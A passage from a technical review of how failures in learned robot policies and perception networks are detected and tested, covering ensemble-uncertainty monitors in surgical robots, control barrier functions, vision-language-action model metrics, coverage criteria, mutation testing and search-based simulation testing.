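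To measure uncertainty, Empleo and colleagues trained an ensemble of such policies on the same demonstrations. The robot follows the average of their sequences. For each step, the software computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$, which records how much each part of the movement varies across the ensemble and how the parts vary together. The largest absolute entry is the uncertainty:

$$u_t = \max \lvert \Sigma_t \rvert$$

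Engineers run the policy in familiar situations and fit a normal distribution to the resulting values. A likelihood-ratio test then compares how well this distribution fits a new value with how well the best-fitting alternative does. If the ratio is too low, the software classes the situation as unfamiliar and returns control to the surgeon. The engineers set the test at the 5% level, which allows about one false alarm in every 20 checks on familiar situations. The task takes 70 steps or more, so if the software checked at every step and the checks were independent, at least 97% of ordinary runs would include a false alarm.

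The experiments covered four disturbances:

| Disturbance | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 12 | Dropped at step 8, detected at step 30 |
| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Detected throughout |
| Pad moved during the approach | 9 | Uncertainty did not always rise |
| Pad moved after insertion | 27 | Detected around step 70 |

The dropped needle went unnoticed for 22 steps, possibly because the pad and the robot's arm mostly hid it from the camera. The lack of alarms when the pad moved is less worrying, because the demonstrations included many pad positions and the policy followed the pad to its new place.

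These results show that uncertainty rises in some unfamiliar situations in one simulator. They don't give a detection rate for individual runs, because at each step the detector used the highest uncertainty among all runs of a scenario. The study also reports no false-alarm rate, and the alarms did not stop the policy.

Empleo and colleagues also acknowledge that spread is ambiguous. Many paths lead to the entry point, so good movements differ widely at the start of an approach and converge at the end. A threshold loose enough for the start may therefore be too loose near the tissue, where errors do more harm.

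### Control barrier functions

Their other safeguard does not use uncertainty at all. A control barrier function is a function h of the robot's position x that is positive inside a safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. A robot that starts inside the region stays there if its velocity v always satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot v \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves, and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

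Suppose a needle tip moves along a line and must not pass the 10 mm mark. Then h(x) = 10 − x, and the condition becomes v ≤ α(10 − x). With α = 2 per second, the speed limit is 12 mm/s at the 4 mm mark, 2 mm/s at 9 mm and zero at 10 mm. If the policy commands a steady 5 mm/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged up to 7.5 mm and reduces it beyond that. The filter never changes commands to retreat.

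In three dimensions, the filter corrects the commanded velocity by adding just enough inward motion:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \max\big(-n\cdot v - \alpha h(x),\ 0\big)\, n$$

where n is a vector of length 1 that points into the safe region. In the example, n = −1, so at 9 mm a command of 5 mm/s becomes 5 − (5 − 2) = 2 mm/s.

Empleo and colleagues used an ellipsoid centred between the points where the needle enters and leaves the tissue. The filter switches on once the needle tip is inside and is meant to stop the robot from pulling the needle out violently and tearing the wound. They tested it offline on a recorded needle path that left the ellipsoid, and the corrected path stayed inside.

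The filter could not be tested live because the simulator could not run a velocity control loop faster than once per second. In the example, the filter allows 2 mm/s at 9 mm, but if the tip keeps that speed for a second, it ends up at 11 mm. The physical robot can accept at least 100 commands per second, and at that rate the tip moves only 0.02 mm between corrections.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot follows the corrected velocity closely enough, and slack in the cables that drive surgical instruments can prevent that. The guarantee also covers only the needle tip's position relative to a region that someone has to place. If the tissue moves, the region has to move with it. Empleo and colleagues suggest using computer vision for this, which would make the safeguard depend on perception again.

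### Calling for a human on real tissue

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, used a physical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical system. Their policy compares the current shape of the tissue with the desired one and outputs how the gripper should move and turn. They trained it only on a simulated soft box, then tested it on chicken and beef.

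An ensemble of five networks completed all 20 trials with familiar shapes and good grip points. The policy failed all 10 such trials with Monte Carlo dropout, so measuring uncertainty this way ruined the movements. The ensemble completed only 1 of 15 harder trials, which involved poor grip points, unfamiliar shapes or tasks such as folding that need several movements in sequence.

The change in the ensemble's spread after the first movement separated successes from failures, because the spread fell further in trials that went on to succeed. The size of the spread hardly separated them. Thompson and colleagues measured the divergence between the two groups' distributions, where 0 means identical. For position, it was 3.11 for the change in spread and 0.36 for its size. They used 30 trials on chicken to set a rule that a human takes over by remote control if the spread falls by less than a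 fixed amount.

In 40 test trials, half on each kind of meat, the policy alone would have failed 21 times. The rule based on position caught 19 of these failures and raised 4 false alarms in the other 19 trials. A stricter version, which also used rotation, caught 20 failures but raised 9 false alarms.

The study reports that success rose from 47.5% to 95%, counting trials that a human finished. With the position rule, the robot finished 15 trials alone, humans took over in 23, and 2 failed. Without the rule, the robot would have finished 19 alone. The gain came from handing over in time, but the rule also handed over some trials that the robot could have finished itself.

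With only 21 failures, missing 2 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. The share of failures also depends on how many hard cases the researchers include. They applied the same thresholds to a two-armed task, where only 1 of 10 trials needed help. The position rule called for a human 7 times, and the rotation rule did so once, in the trial that needed help. One failure is far too few to estimate how often either rule would catch others. Meat on a bench also doesn't bleed or move with breathing, as tissue in a living patient does.

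### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple". It outputs a short sequence of actions, each usually consisting of seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. Developers often train these models on recordings from many robots and then fine-tune them for one robot.

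Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, tested three vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA) on two simulated robot arms. The four tasks were to pick up an object, move it near another, put it on another and put it in another. Each model attempted 500 scenes per task, and 908 of the 6,000 runs succeeded. Two engineers graded the successful runs as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled disagreements.

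The grades showed differences that were not visible in the success rates. In the picking task, π0 succeeded 161 times and SpatialVLA 191 times, but only 51 of π0's successes were high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's. Low-quality successes included runs in which the robot dropped the object several times or kept bumping into things.

Valle and colleagues then computed eight uncertainty metrics and five quality metrics. Four of them use the probabilities $p_i$ that a model assigns to the possible values of each number in an action. The others use the commanded actions $a_t$ or the gripper's actual path $r_t$.

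| Metric | Value at one time step |
|---|---|
| *Uncertainty* | |
| Token probability | $1 - \max_i p_i$ |
| Prediction confidence score | 1 − (highest probability − second highest) |
| DeepGini | $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ |
| Action position instability | $\lvert a_t - a_{t-1} \rvert$ |
| Action velocity instability | $\lvert a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2} \rvert$ |
| Action acceleration instability | $\lvert a_t - 3a_{t-1} + 3a_{t-2} - a_{t-3} \rvert$ |
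| Execution variability | Standard deviation of $a_t$ over four repeats on the same input |
| *Quality* | |
| Trajectory position, velocity and acceleration instability (three metrics) | The same three differences, with $r_t$ in place of $a_t$ |
| Trajectory instability | Root mean square of the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) over the whole run |
| Optimal trajectory difference | $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \Delta d_t)$, where $\Delta d_t$ is the change in the scaled distance to the goal |

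The software averages each uncertainty metric over the numbers that make up an action. When an action is a single number, steady commands of 2, 2, 2, 2 score zero on all three instability metrics, while commands of 2, −2, 2, −2 score 4, 8 and 16. A robot that never moves also scores zero, so it appears to have no uncertainty.

The table below shows how three of the metrics correlated with the engineers' grades. A positive value means that runs with higher uncertainty or rougher motion tended to get worse grades. The table leaves out OpenVLA's results for the last two tasks, where the model had only 9 and 6 successes.

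| Task and model | Graded runs | Entropy | Action velocity instability | Trajectory velocity instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, OpenVLA | 32 | 0.443 | 0.412 | 0.651 |
| Pick up, π0 | 161 | 0.173 | 0.833 | 0.699 |
| Pick up, SpatialVLA | 191 | 0.597 | 0.608 | 0.561 |
| Move near, OpenVLA | 69 | −0.079 | 0.181 | 0.066 |
| Move near, π0 | 60 | 0.360 | 0.131 | 0.383 |
| Move near, SpatialVLA | 104 | 0.482 | 0.285 | 0.423 |
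| Put in, π0 | 72 | −0.084 | 0.077 | 0.261 |
| Put in, SpatialVLA | 42 | 0.547 | 0.348 | 0.500 |
| Put on, π0 | 93 | 0.373 | 0.768 | 0.597 |
| Put on, SpatialVLA | 69 | 0.318 | 0.411 | 0.304 |

No metric works in every case. For π0, the correlation for token probability changed sign, from 0.602 when picking up an object to −0.657 when putting it on another. In the second task, the runs that looked most uncertain tended to be the best ones, so a threshold chosen on one task could do harm on the other. Some of the correlations are also imprecise; with 42 runs, a value of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.59.

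Execution variability performed worst. In half of the combinations of task and model, the repeats gave identical outputs, so no correlation could be calculated. Computing this metric also added one to three seconds to each decision. None of the metrics captured the object's final orientation, which matters for objects such as an open bottle.

Separating success from failure was harder still. For π0's picking runs, a high-quality success had greater action velocity instability than a failed run in only 10% of comparisons. The figure was 39% for medium-quality successes and 66% for low-quality ones, so low-quality successes tended to look more uncertain than failures. Part of the reason may be that the robot did not move at all in some failed runs, which a simple check for minimum movement would catch.

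The optimal trajectory difference separated successes from failures far better. But it measures whether the gripper gets closer to the goal, which is almost the definition of success, and it requires the target's true position, which is available in simulation but often not on a real robot. All of these comparisons use averages over complete runs, so they show that uncertain runs tended to be worse, but not that a monitor could have stopped them in time.

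### Checking the result of an action

A policy's outputs may look normal during a failure. If a needle slips in the gripper and the policy keeps producing its usual movements, an ensemble's predictions may spread no more than usual. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether the camera images change as they should after each action.

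Huang and colleagues' monitor is a separate network trained only on successful demonstrations. It takes features from four recent images and the next four commanded actions, and learns which image features normally follow. During operation, the monitor scores how unusual the observed features are. To set the alarm threshold, they ran the policy until they had 19 successful runs of each task and took the highest score in any of them. This method is conformal prediction with each whole run treated as one sample. It limits the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run to 5% if the runs are exchangeable, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch failures.

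They tested two tasks in simulation (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two on a physical da Vinci Research Kit with synthetic tissue (pulling tissue aside and inserting a small tube). For comparison, they adapted the ensemble method of Thompson and colleagues, using three policies. Here are the overall results and some of the 20 kinds of failure:

| Failure | Setting | Detected by image monitor (wrist camera) | Detected by ensemble spread |
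|---|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | Simulation | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Needle slipping | Simulation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Blood on the image, needle task | Simulation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stray needle in view | Physical robot | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tube misaligned | Physical robot | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Frozen camera image | Physical robot | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All failures | Both | 306 of 320 | 103 of 320 |

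Both methods raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. The image monitor caught only 46% of failures when it used a fixed camera farther away instead of the wrist camera. Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open. The wrist-camera monitor caught 98.7% of these but 87.8% of the failures that arose naturally. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

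On the physical robot alone, the monitor caught 76 of 80 failures and raised no false alarms in 40 successful runs. With only 40 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. At the 5 mm/s of the earlier example, a needle would travel about 5 mm in that time.

### From alarms to better outcomes

An alarm doesn't always mean that the robot is about to fail. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that can call another AI model for help. When the researchers let the policy continue alone from 59 states where it had first called for help, it succeeded in 62.5% of trials. From states just before the other model intervened, it succeeded in 30% of trials.

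Predicting a failure early may not help much without an effective way to respond. According to *Body and Soul* (2026), Soddy and colleagues predicted a policy's failures early, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably improved success. *CarryOn* (2026) reports a successful recovery in assistive robotics. A food-serving robot dropped a carrot back into a pan when an operator disturbed it, and its policy could not pick the carrot up again. Monitoring software then started a separate recovery procedure, which grasped the carrot so that the policy could finish the task. Only one of the demonstration's two runs involved a drop, so it shows that recovery is possible but not how often it works.

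Training data on physical failures is also scarce. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), monitors for two tasks on a real robot learned from at most 11 and 14 failures. The best monitor had a detection score of 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. An operator also stops a real robot soon after it goes wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the images from failed attempts came after the failure began. In simulation, where failed runs continued to the time limit, the share was about 65%.

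Live tissue limits experiments even more. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes tests of a policy for removing the appendix on four live rabbits, with a surgeon supervising. The surgeon placed the instruments, told the policy which phase of the operation it was in and could take back control at any time. The policy completed the operation in three rabbits. In the fourth, a conventional check on the robot's joint limits stopped the arm during the handover of control to the policy, before the policy acted on any tissue. All four animals survived. The policy succeeded in all three operations it began, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. Neither this study nor those on suturing, soft tissue and image monitoring involved patients.

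## Testing the network and judging the tests

A test of a perception network needs an input, such as a photograph of a laptop, and a test oracle, which is a method for judging whether the network's output is acceptable. Engineers run these tests on the network alone, without a moving robot. They have to choose the inputs, determine the correct answers and decide when to stop testing.

When to stop testing depends on the purpose of the tests. Engineers who want to know how often a network fails need a random sample of images from the operational design domain. The failure rate they hope to demonstrate determines the sample size, as with the 30,000 products in Sicking and colleagues' factory example. Engineers who want to find and repair faults would waste most of their effort on such a sample, because a good network handles most of the images easily. They need a way to pick images on which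 the network is likely to fail, and a way to measure how thorough the resulting set of tests (the test suite) is.

### Finding out the right answer

The oracle is usually a person who labels the images, which makes each test labour-intensive. Even the generated images in the sticker-detection study had to be labelled by hand, because including stickers in a prompt does not determine where they appear in the image.

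Testing a detector also requires a rule for comparing its boxes with the true ones. The rule is usually intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection often counts as correct if this value is above 0.5 and the class is right. If the box around a screw is 10 pixels square and lies 3 pixels to one side of the true position, the value is 70/130, or 0.54, and the detection passes. A screwdriver that was off by 30% of the screw's width would probably miss the slot, so engineers should base the threshold on what the robot does with the box.

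In metamorphic testing, engineers create more tests from one labelled image by changing it in ways that should not affect the correct answer. For example, darkening a photograph of screws does not move them, so the original labels still apply as long as the screws remain visible.

A second network can also serve as a test oracle, without labelled data. If two classifiers disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that both are right, because they may make the same mistake.

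### Coverage criteria and their critics

For ordinary software, testers often measure which lines or branches of the code their tests execute. In 2017 the developers of a tool called DeepXplore carried this idea over to neural networks as neuron coverage. For a test suite T, a set of units N and a threshold θ, it is

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : o_n(t) > \theta \text{ for some } t \in T\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

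where $o_n(t)$ is the output of unit n for test t. If a suite pushes 900 of 1,000 units above the threshold at least once, its coverage is 90%.

High neuron coverage turned out to be too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%. Later criteria are harder to satisfy. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, surprise coverage, measures how far the network's activity on a test input is from its activity on the training data.

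DeepImportance, which Simos Gerasimou and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures how well a test suite covers the few units in a layer that contribute most to the network's decisions. It finds these units by tracing each output back through the network. It then groups each selected unit's outputs on the training data into clusters. Coverage is the share of all possible combinations, with one cluster per unit, that the test suite reaches. With six units and three clusters each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Each image reaches only one, so a suite of 150 images can cover at most 21%.

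All these criteria are based on the assumption that exercising more of the network's internal behaviour finds more faults. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption on four sets of images and five networks. Several wrong answers may have one cause, so they grouped similar mistakes into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. They found no correlation between the coverage criteria they studied and the number of faults that ordinary images revealed. Earlier evaluations had mostly used adversarial images, which do tend to increase coverage.

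A measure of how varied the images are did better. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used an existing network to turn each image into a list of features, stacked the lists as rows of a matrix V, and computed

$$G = \det(V V^{T})$$

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while two near-duplicates with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score 0.01. This geometric diversity was positively correlated with faults, and computing it requires neither labels nor access to the network under test. However, the features came from a network trained on a large general collection of images, and may not capture what matters in an ultrasound scan.

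Defenders of coverage replied that the older criteria were too crude. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan and colleagues (2021) argue that these criteria treat each unit separately and reduce continuous outputs to states such as on and off. Their alternative, Neural Coverage, adds up how much the outputs in each layer vary, individually and together. They report that it correlates with both the diversity of a test suite and its ability to reveal faults.

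Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that Neural Coverage can fall when a test suite grows. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger suite still includes the original tests. Yuan and colleagues' software avoids this by ignoring tests that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the result by up to 10.42%. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

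Kim and colleagues still defend coverage in principle. They argue that it differs from the ability to reveal faults, since a suite made up only of rare cases could find many faults while leaving most ordinary situations untested. This distinction is reasonable, but it limits what coverage can contribute to a safety argument. High coverage shows that the tests exercised much of the network, not that the outputs were right or that few faults remain.

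### Choosing images by uncertainty

A robot's camera can record thousands of images in a shift, far more than anyone will label. Uncertainty-based selection ranks the unlabelled images by how unsure the network is and sends the top of the list to a person. DeepGini, which Valle and colleagues also used as an uncertainty metric for robot policies, needs only one pass through the network:

$$\text{DeepGini}(x) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

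Here $p_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class c. The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from these probabilities differ. It is 0 when the network assigns all the probability to one class, and with three classes it is at most 2/3.

Suppose that a network has classified five ultrasound images. The true classes in this invented example are unknown until someone labels the images.

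| Image | Artery | Vein | Background | DeepGini | True class | Network right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.660 | Vein | No |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.545 | Vein | No |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.460 | Vein | Yes |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.185 | Background | Yes |
| E | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.039 | Artery | No |

With time to label only two images, the engineer would label A and B and find two mistakes. Two images picked at random would contain 1.2 mistakes on average. But the mistake that could cause a punctured artery is in image E, which is at the bottom of the list because the network was confident in its wrong answer.

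Researchers often score a ranking by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If n images contain m mistakes at positions $r_1, \dots, r_m$ in the list, then

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_m}{nm} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

In the example, the mistakes are at positions 1, 2 and 5, which gives 0.57. A random order averages 0.50, and the best possible order scores 0.70.

*Enhancing DNN Test Data Selection Through Uncertainty-Based and Data Distribution-Aware Approaches* (Demir, 2024) found that selecting test images by uncertainty was effective at finding mistakes in image classifiers. A model that combined several uncertainty metrics ranked the images better than existing methods. Demir recommends starting with images that resemble the training data, which the network should classify correctly, and adding unfamiliar ones afterwards. Detectors are likely to be harder to test this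 way, because accuracy and uncertainty were only weakly to moderately correlated in the sticker study, and an object that the network never detects has no uncertainty score to rank.

Selected images also give a misleading error rate. The network is wrong on both A and B, but on only three of the five images overall. A confusion matrix used to estimate error probabilities for a model of the robot has to come from a separate random sample.

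### Altering the network to test the tests

Mutation analysis measures how well a test suite detects deliberately introduced faults. In ordinary software, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small change such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. A suite that misses most of these faults probably misses real ones too.

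Studies of Java projects and of production code at Google provide good evidence that, in conventional programs, tests that kill mutants also tend to detect real bugs.

Mutation testing is harder for neural networks because training is random. Two copies trained on the same data disagree on some images, so one changed answer does not prove that a test detected the mutation. Researchers therefore train or run each version several times and count a mutant as killed only if its results differ from the original's by a statistically significant amount.

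Some tools introduce the damage by altering the training data or the training program and then training a new network. Others alter the finished network, which takes much less computation. In *UAMTERS* (2026), Lu and colleagues instead degrade the network by disabling random units each time it makes a prediction, using Monte Carlo dropout or MC-DropBlock, without changing its weights.

### How UAMTERS scores a suite

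Lu and colleagues first run the original network on the suite and keep only the images it passes. They then run the original and each mutant repeatedly on these images and compare their detections. Two boxes match if they have the same class and an intersection over union above 0.5. A miss is an object that only the original detected, and a ghost is an object that only the mutant detected.

The traditional score is the share of mutants that a test suite kills, judged on whole images. A suite kills a mutant if at least one of its images shows misses or ghosts significantly more often than expected by chance.

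The new scores count objects instead. With k matches, m misses and g ghosts, they are

$$\text{miss score} = \frac{m}{k+m} \qquad \text{ghost score} = \frac{g}{k+m+g} \qquad \text{combined score} = \frac{m+g}{k+m+g}$$

Suppose the original network detects ten faces in a test suite, and a mutant detects six of them, misses four and adds two ghosts. The mutant's miss score is 4/10 = 0.40, its ghost score is 2/12 = 0.17 and its combined score is 6/12 = 0.50.

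A further score measures how far the boxes shifted, as the average of 1 minus the intersection over union across all matches. The last group measures the change in uncertainty:

$$\text{uncertainty score} = \lvert U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{mutant}} \rvert$$

Here U is one of the five uncertainty metrics from the sticker study. Computing each metric separately for matches, misses and ghosts gives 15 scores, bringing the total number of new scores to 19. Some are redundant, since four of the five uncertainty scores for missed objects are identical to three decimal places on every network.

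### Three robots

The networks came from three robots. The Danish Technological Institute supplied the sticker-removal robot and another that takes laptops apart. The third is the TIAGo Pro, made by the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics. It has wheels and an arm, and uses face detection when it interacts with people.

| Robot | Networks | Test suites |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker removal | Five sticker detectors (two versions of Faster R-CNN, two of RetinaNet, and SSD300) | 150 real photographs; 150 images from each of two image generators |
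| Laptop disassembly | One screw detector (YOLOv11) | 25 photographs in normal light; 125 at varied exposures |
| TIAGo Pro | Two face detectors (YuNet and a smaller version) | 1,416 photographs with 1 to 3 faces; 309 with 4 to 9; 88 with 10 or more |

The paper's text counts seven networks, but its own table lists eight, and it gives results for all eight.

Lu and colleagues used nine dropout rates from 0.10 to 0.50. For DropBlock, they combined the same nine rates with block sizes of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which gives 45 settings. Each network therefore has 54 mutants. Fewer than 54 are probably distinct, because DropBlock with a block size of 1 is much like ordinary dropout.

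The results for the first face detector show the contrast between the two kinds of score most clearly:

| Score | 1 to 3 faces | 4 to 9 faces | 10 or more faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image level (misses and ghosts) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Object level, misses | 0.499 | 0.320 | 0.192 |
| Object level, ghosts | 0.346 | 0.270 | 0.175 |
| Object level, combined | 0.662 | 0.496 | 0.327 |
| Box shift | 0.580 | 0.419 | 0.304 |

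The image-level score cannot separate these suites because a mutant is killed if it noticeably changes the output on just one image. If a mutant does so on 10% of images, the chance that a suite of 88 images contains none of them is 0.9⁸⁸, or about 1 in 10,000. Every suite here is large enough to kill all 54 mutants and so gets the maximum score. The object-level scores also count differences after the first, so they can still vary between suites.

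Lu and colleagues conclude that suites with fewer objects per image better reveal failures caused by uncertainty. That holds per object but not necessarily per image. At a miss score of 0.499, about one face is missed in an image where the original detects two, while at 0.192, about two are missed in an image where it detects ten. An engineer who pays for labels by the image might reasonably prefer the crowded images.

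The image-level score is sometimes useful. For the screw detector, its value for misses and ghosts was 0.204 on the 25 photographs in normal light and 1.000 on the 125 at varied exposures. The combined object-level scores were 0.000 and 0.008. The cruder image-level score separated the suites more clearly because this network was so hard to disturb, though the second suite also had five times as many chances to kill each mutant.

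Four of the five sticker detectors had their lowest combined scores on the real photographs and their highest on the images from Stable Diffusion 3. SSD300 scored highest on the real photographs, at 0.635, compared with 0.500 and 0.515 on the generated ones. The same test suite can therefore look strongest or weakest depending on the network. The difference may be partly because the researchers inserted dropout in the last layers of SSD300's detection head but in an earlier part of the other four networks.

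### What the scores leave open

Most of the scores rose steadily with the dropout rate. For the object-level and box-shift scores, the rank correlation with the rate was between 0.80 and 1.00 on every network. This confirms that the scores respond to injected noise, which is expected because disabling more units makes the output differ more.

Some uncertainty scores moved the other way. On both face detectors, the score based on the predictive surface of matched objects fell as the dropout rate rose, with a correlation of −0.95. An engineer who watched only that score would see it improve as the detector got worse. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the mutants miss the difficult faces, so the matches include only easy ones with stable boxes.

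A bigger gap is that nobody independently measured which suites were better. The new scores differ between suites, and in most cases the differences are statistically significant, but the average brightness of the photographs might separate the suites just as well. To show that a higher score means a better suite, researchers would have to check whether high-scoring suites find more real faults. The paper states this link between scores and faults as a premise of mutation testing and does not test it.

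The scores also compare each mutant with the original network, not with human labels. A suite scores high when random noise changes many detections, which shows that the network is fragile on those images but not that the robot will meet such noise. A dirty lens or an unfamiliar laptop may cause quite different errors than disabling random units does. None of the tasks was clinical, and the face detectors ran on a public collection of photographs, not on images from a robot at work.

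### Mutants based on real mistakes

DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, bases its mutations on mistakes that developers have made. Its designers collected faults from a programmers' forum, public code repositories and interviews, derived 35 kinds of mutation from them, and implemented 24. Some damage the training data, for instance by changing labels, deleting images or removing examples of classes that are already rare. Others change the training program, for instance by lowering the learning rate or using a different loss function (the quantity that training is meant to minimise). DeepCrime then trains each altered version several times.

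In *UAMTERS*, Lu and colleagues point out that DeepCrime changes dropout only as a training setting, so it does not imitate a network that is uncertain during operation. Because the two tools imitate different problems, a test suite that does well against random noise may still miss the effects of many wrong training labels.

Whether mutants behave like real faults is something researchers can measure. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, collected 86 real faults in image and data classifiers, together with the repaired versions. They made mutants of each repaired version with DeepCrime and with DeepMutation++, a tool that alters networks after training, and trained every version five times. For each test t, they computed the killing probability K(t), which is the share of the five runs in which the repaired network was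 right and the altered one wrong. They then compared each mutant M with the real fault F:

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min\big(K_M(t), K_F(t)\big)}{\sum_t K_M(t)} \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t \min\big(K_M(t), K_F(t)\big)}{\sum_t \max\big(K_M(t), K_F(t)\big)}$$

Coupling is high if the tests that detect the mutant also detect the fault. Similarity is high only if this works in both directions.

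Suppose that three tests have killing probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for a mutant, and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 for the real fault. The smaller probabilities for each test add up to 1.0. Dividing this by the mutant's total of 1.2 gives a coupling of 0.83, and dividing it by the total of the larger probabilities, 2.2, gives a similarity of 0.45. The third test is the best at detecting the real fault but never detects the mutant, so an engineer who kept only the tests that kill the mutant would discard it.

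DeepCrime's mutants were more realistic. They had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest typical similarity for 64, although Ahmed and colleagues decided ties in DeepCrime's favour. The similarity was still low, with medians of roughly 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime's kinds of mutation. Faults in training data were harder to imitate than faults in training programs. This is discouraging for testing robots, because their perception networks often fail when something was missing from the training images.

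The study did not include the *UAMTERS* mutants. The most similar operator it tested, from DeepMutation++, sets the output of chosen units to zero. Among the mutations made after training, this one had the highest coupling, about 0.50, compared with about 0.60 for the best DeepCrime mutation. But it disables the same units on every image, whereas dropout picks new ones each time, so the result is only weak evidence about how realistic dropout mutants are.

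An engineer needs to know whether test suites with higher mutation scores find more faults. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this directly. They measured coupling, which compares individual mutants with individual faults, and none of their faults came from a robot or an object detector.

The more realistic mutants take a long time to make and analyse. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, cite an experiment in which DeepCrime took more than 123 hours to do this for LeNet-5, a very small network that reads handwritten digits. They propose dropping the least useful kinds of mutation in advance and keeping those whose mutants resemble real faults and are hard to kill. On faults held back for validation, this reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6% while maintaining typical levels of both qualities. Even if the time also fell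 by 55.6%, LeNet-5 would still take about 55 hours, and a sticker detector would probably take longer because it is a far larger network.

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) presents a substitute for the mutation score that avoids retraining and correlates with the score across 15 types of fault. However, the link between the mutation score itself and real faults is still uncertain.

A few mutants aimed at a known danger take much less work than a full set. For the blood-drawing robot, engineers could delete most of the small arteries from the training images, retrain the ultrasound network several times and run the existing test suite on the retrained networks. If the test results do not distinguish these networks from the original, the suite probably contains too few small arteries to detect the same gap in the real training data.

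## Testing the whole robot in simulation

To find out what a robot does after its network makes a mistake, engineers have to run the perception, the controller and the robot's body together. A simulator lets them do this many times without breaking anything. They still cannot try every situation, so search-based testing uses an optimisation algorithm to look for situations in which the robot violates or nearly violates a requirement.

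### The search loop

Engineers describe a scenario as a list of numbers, such as the position and size of each obstacle. The simulator runs the robot through the scenario, and a program scores how close the robot came to violating the requirement. The search algorithm then changes some of the numbers and runs the simulation again. It keeps the changes that bring the robot closer to a violation, and it stops when it reaches the maximum number of simulations.

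In an invented example, an inspection drone crosses a factory yard in a straight line. A pole stands to one side of the line, and the wind pushes the drone towards it. The drone must stay at least 1.5 m from every obstacle. The scenario has two parameters, the pole's distance d from the planned line and the wind speed w. The score is

$$s(d, w) = \min_t c(t) - 1.5$$

where c(t) is the clearance, the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle at time t. A negative score is a violation.

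| Run | Pole distance (m) | Wind (m/s) | Minimum clearance (m) | Score | Search algorithm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.2 | Starting point |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.2 | Keep |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | Discard |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Keep |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | Report violation |

In run 3 the pole is closer to the line, but the clearance is larger because the drone detects the pole and makes a wide detour. A pole 3 m away doesn't trigger the detour, and a strong wind then carries the drone too close to it. An engineer who placed poles by hand might have tested only the nearest ones.

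The first four runs all pass, so pass-or-fail results alone would give the algorithm no basis for continuing from run 4. Even with a score, an algorithm that accepts only improvements can get stuck where every small change makes the score worse. Many tools instead use evolutionary algorithms, which keep a group of scenarios and repeatedly alter or combine the best ones.

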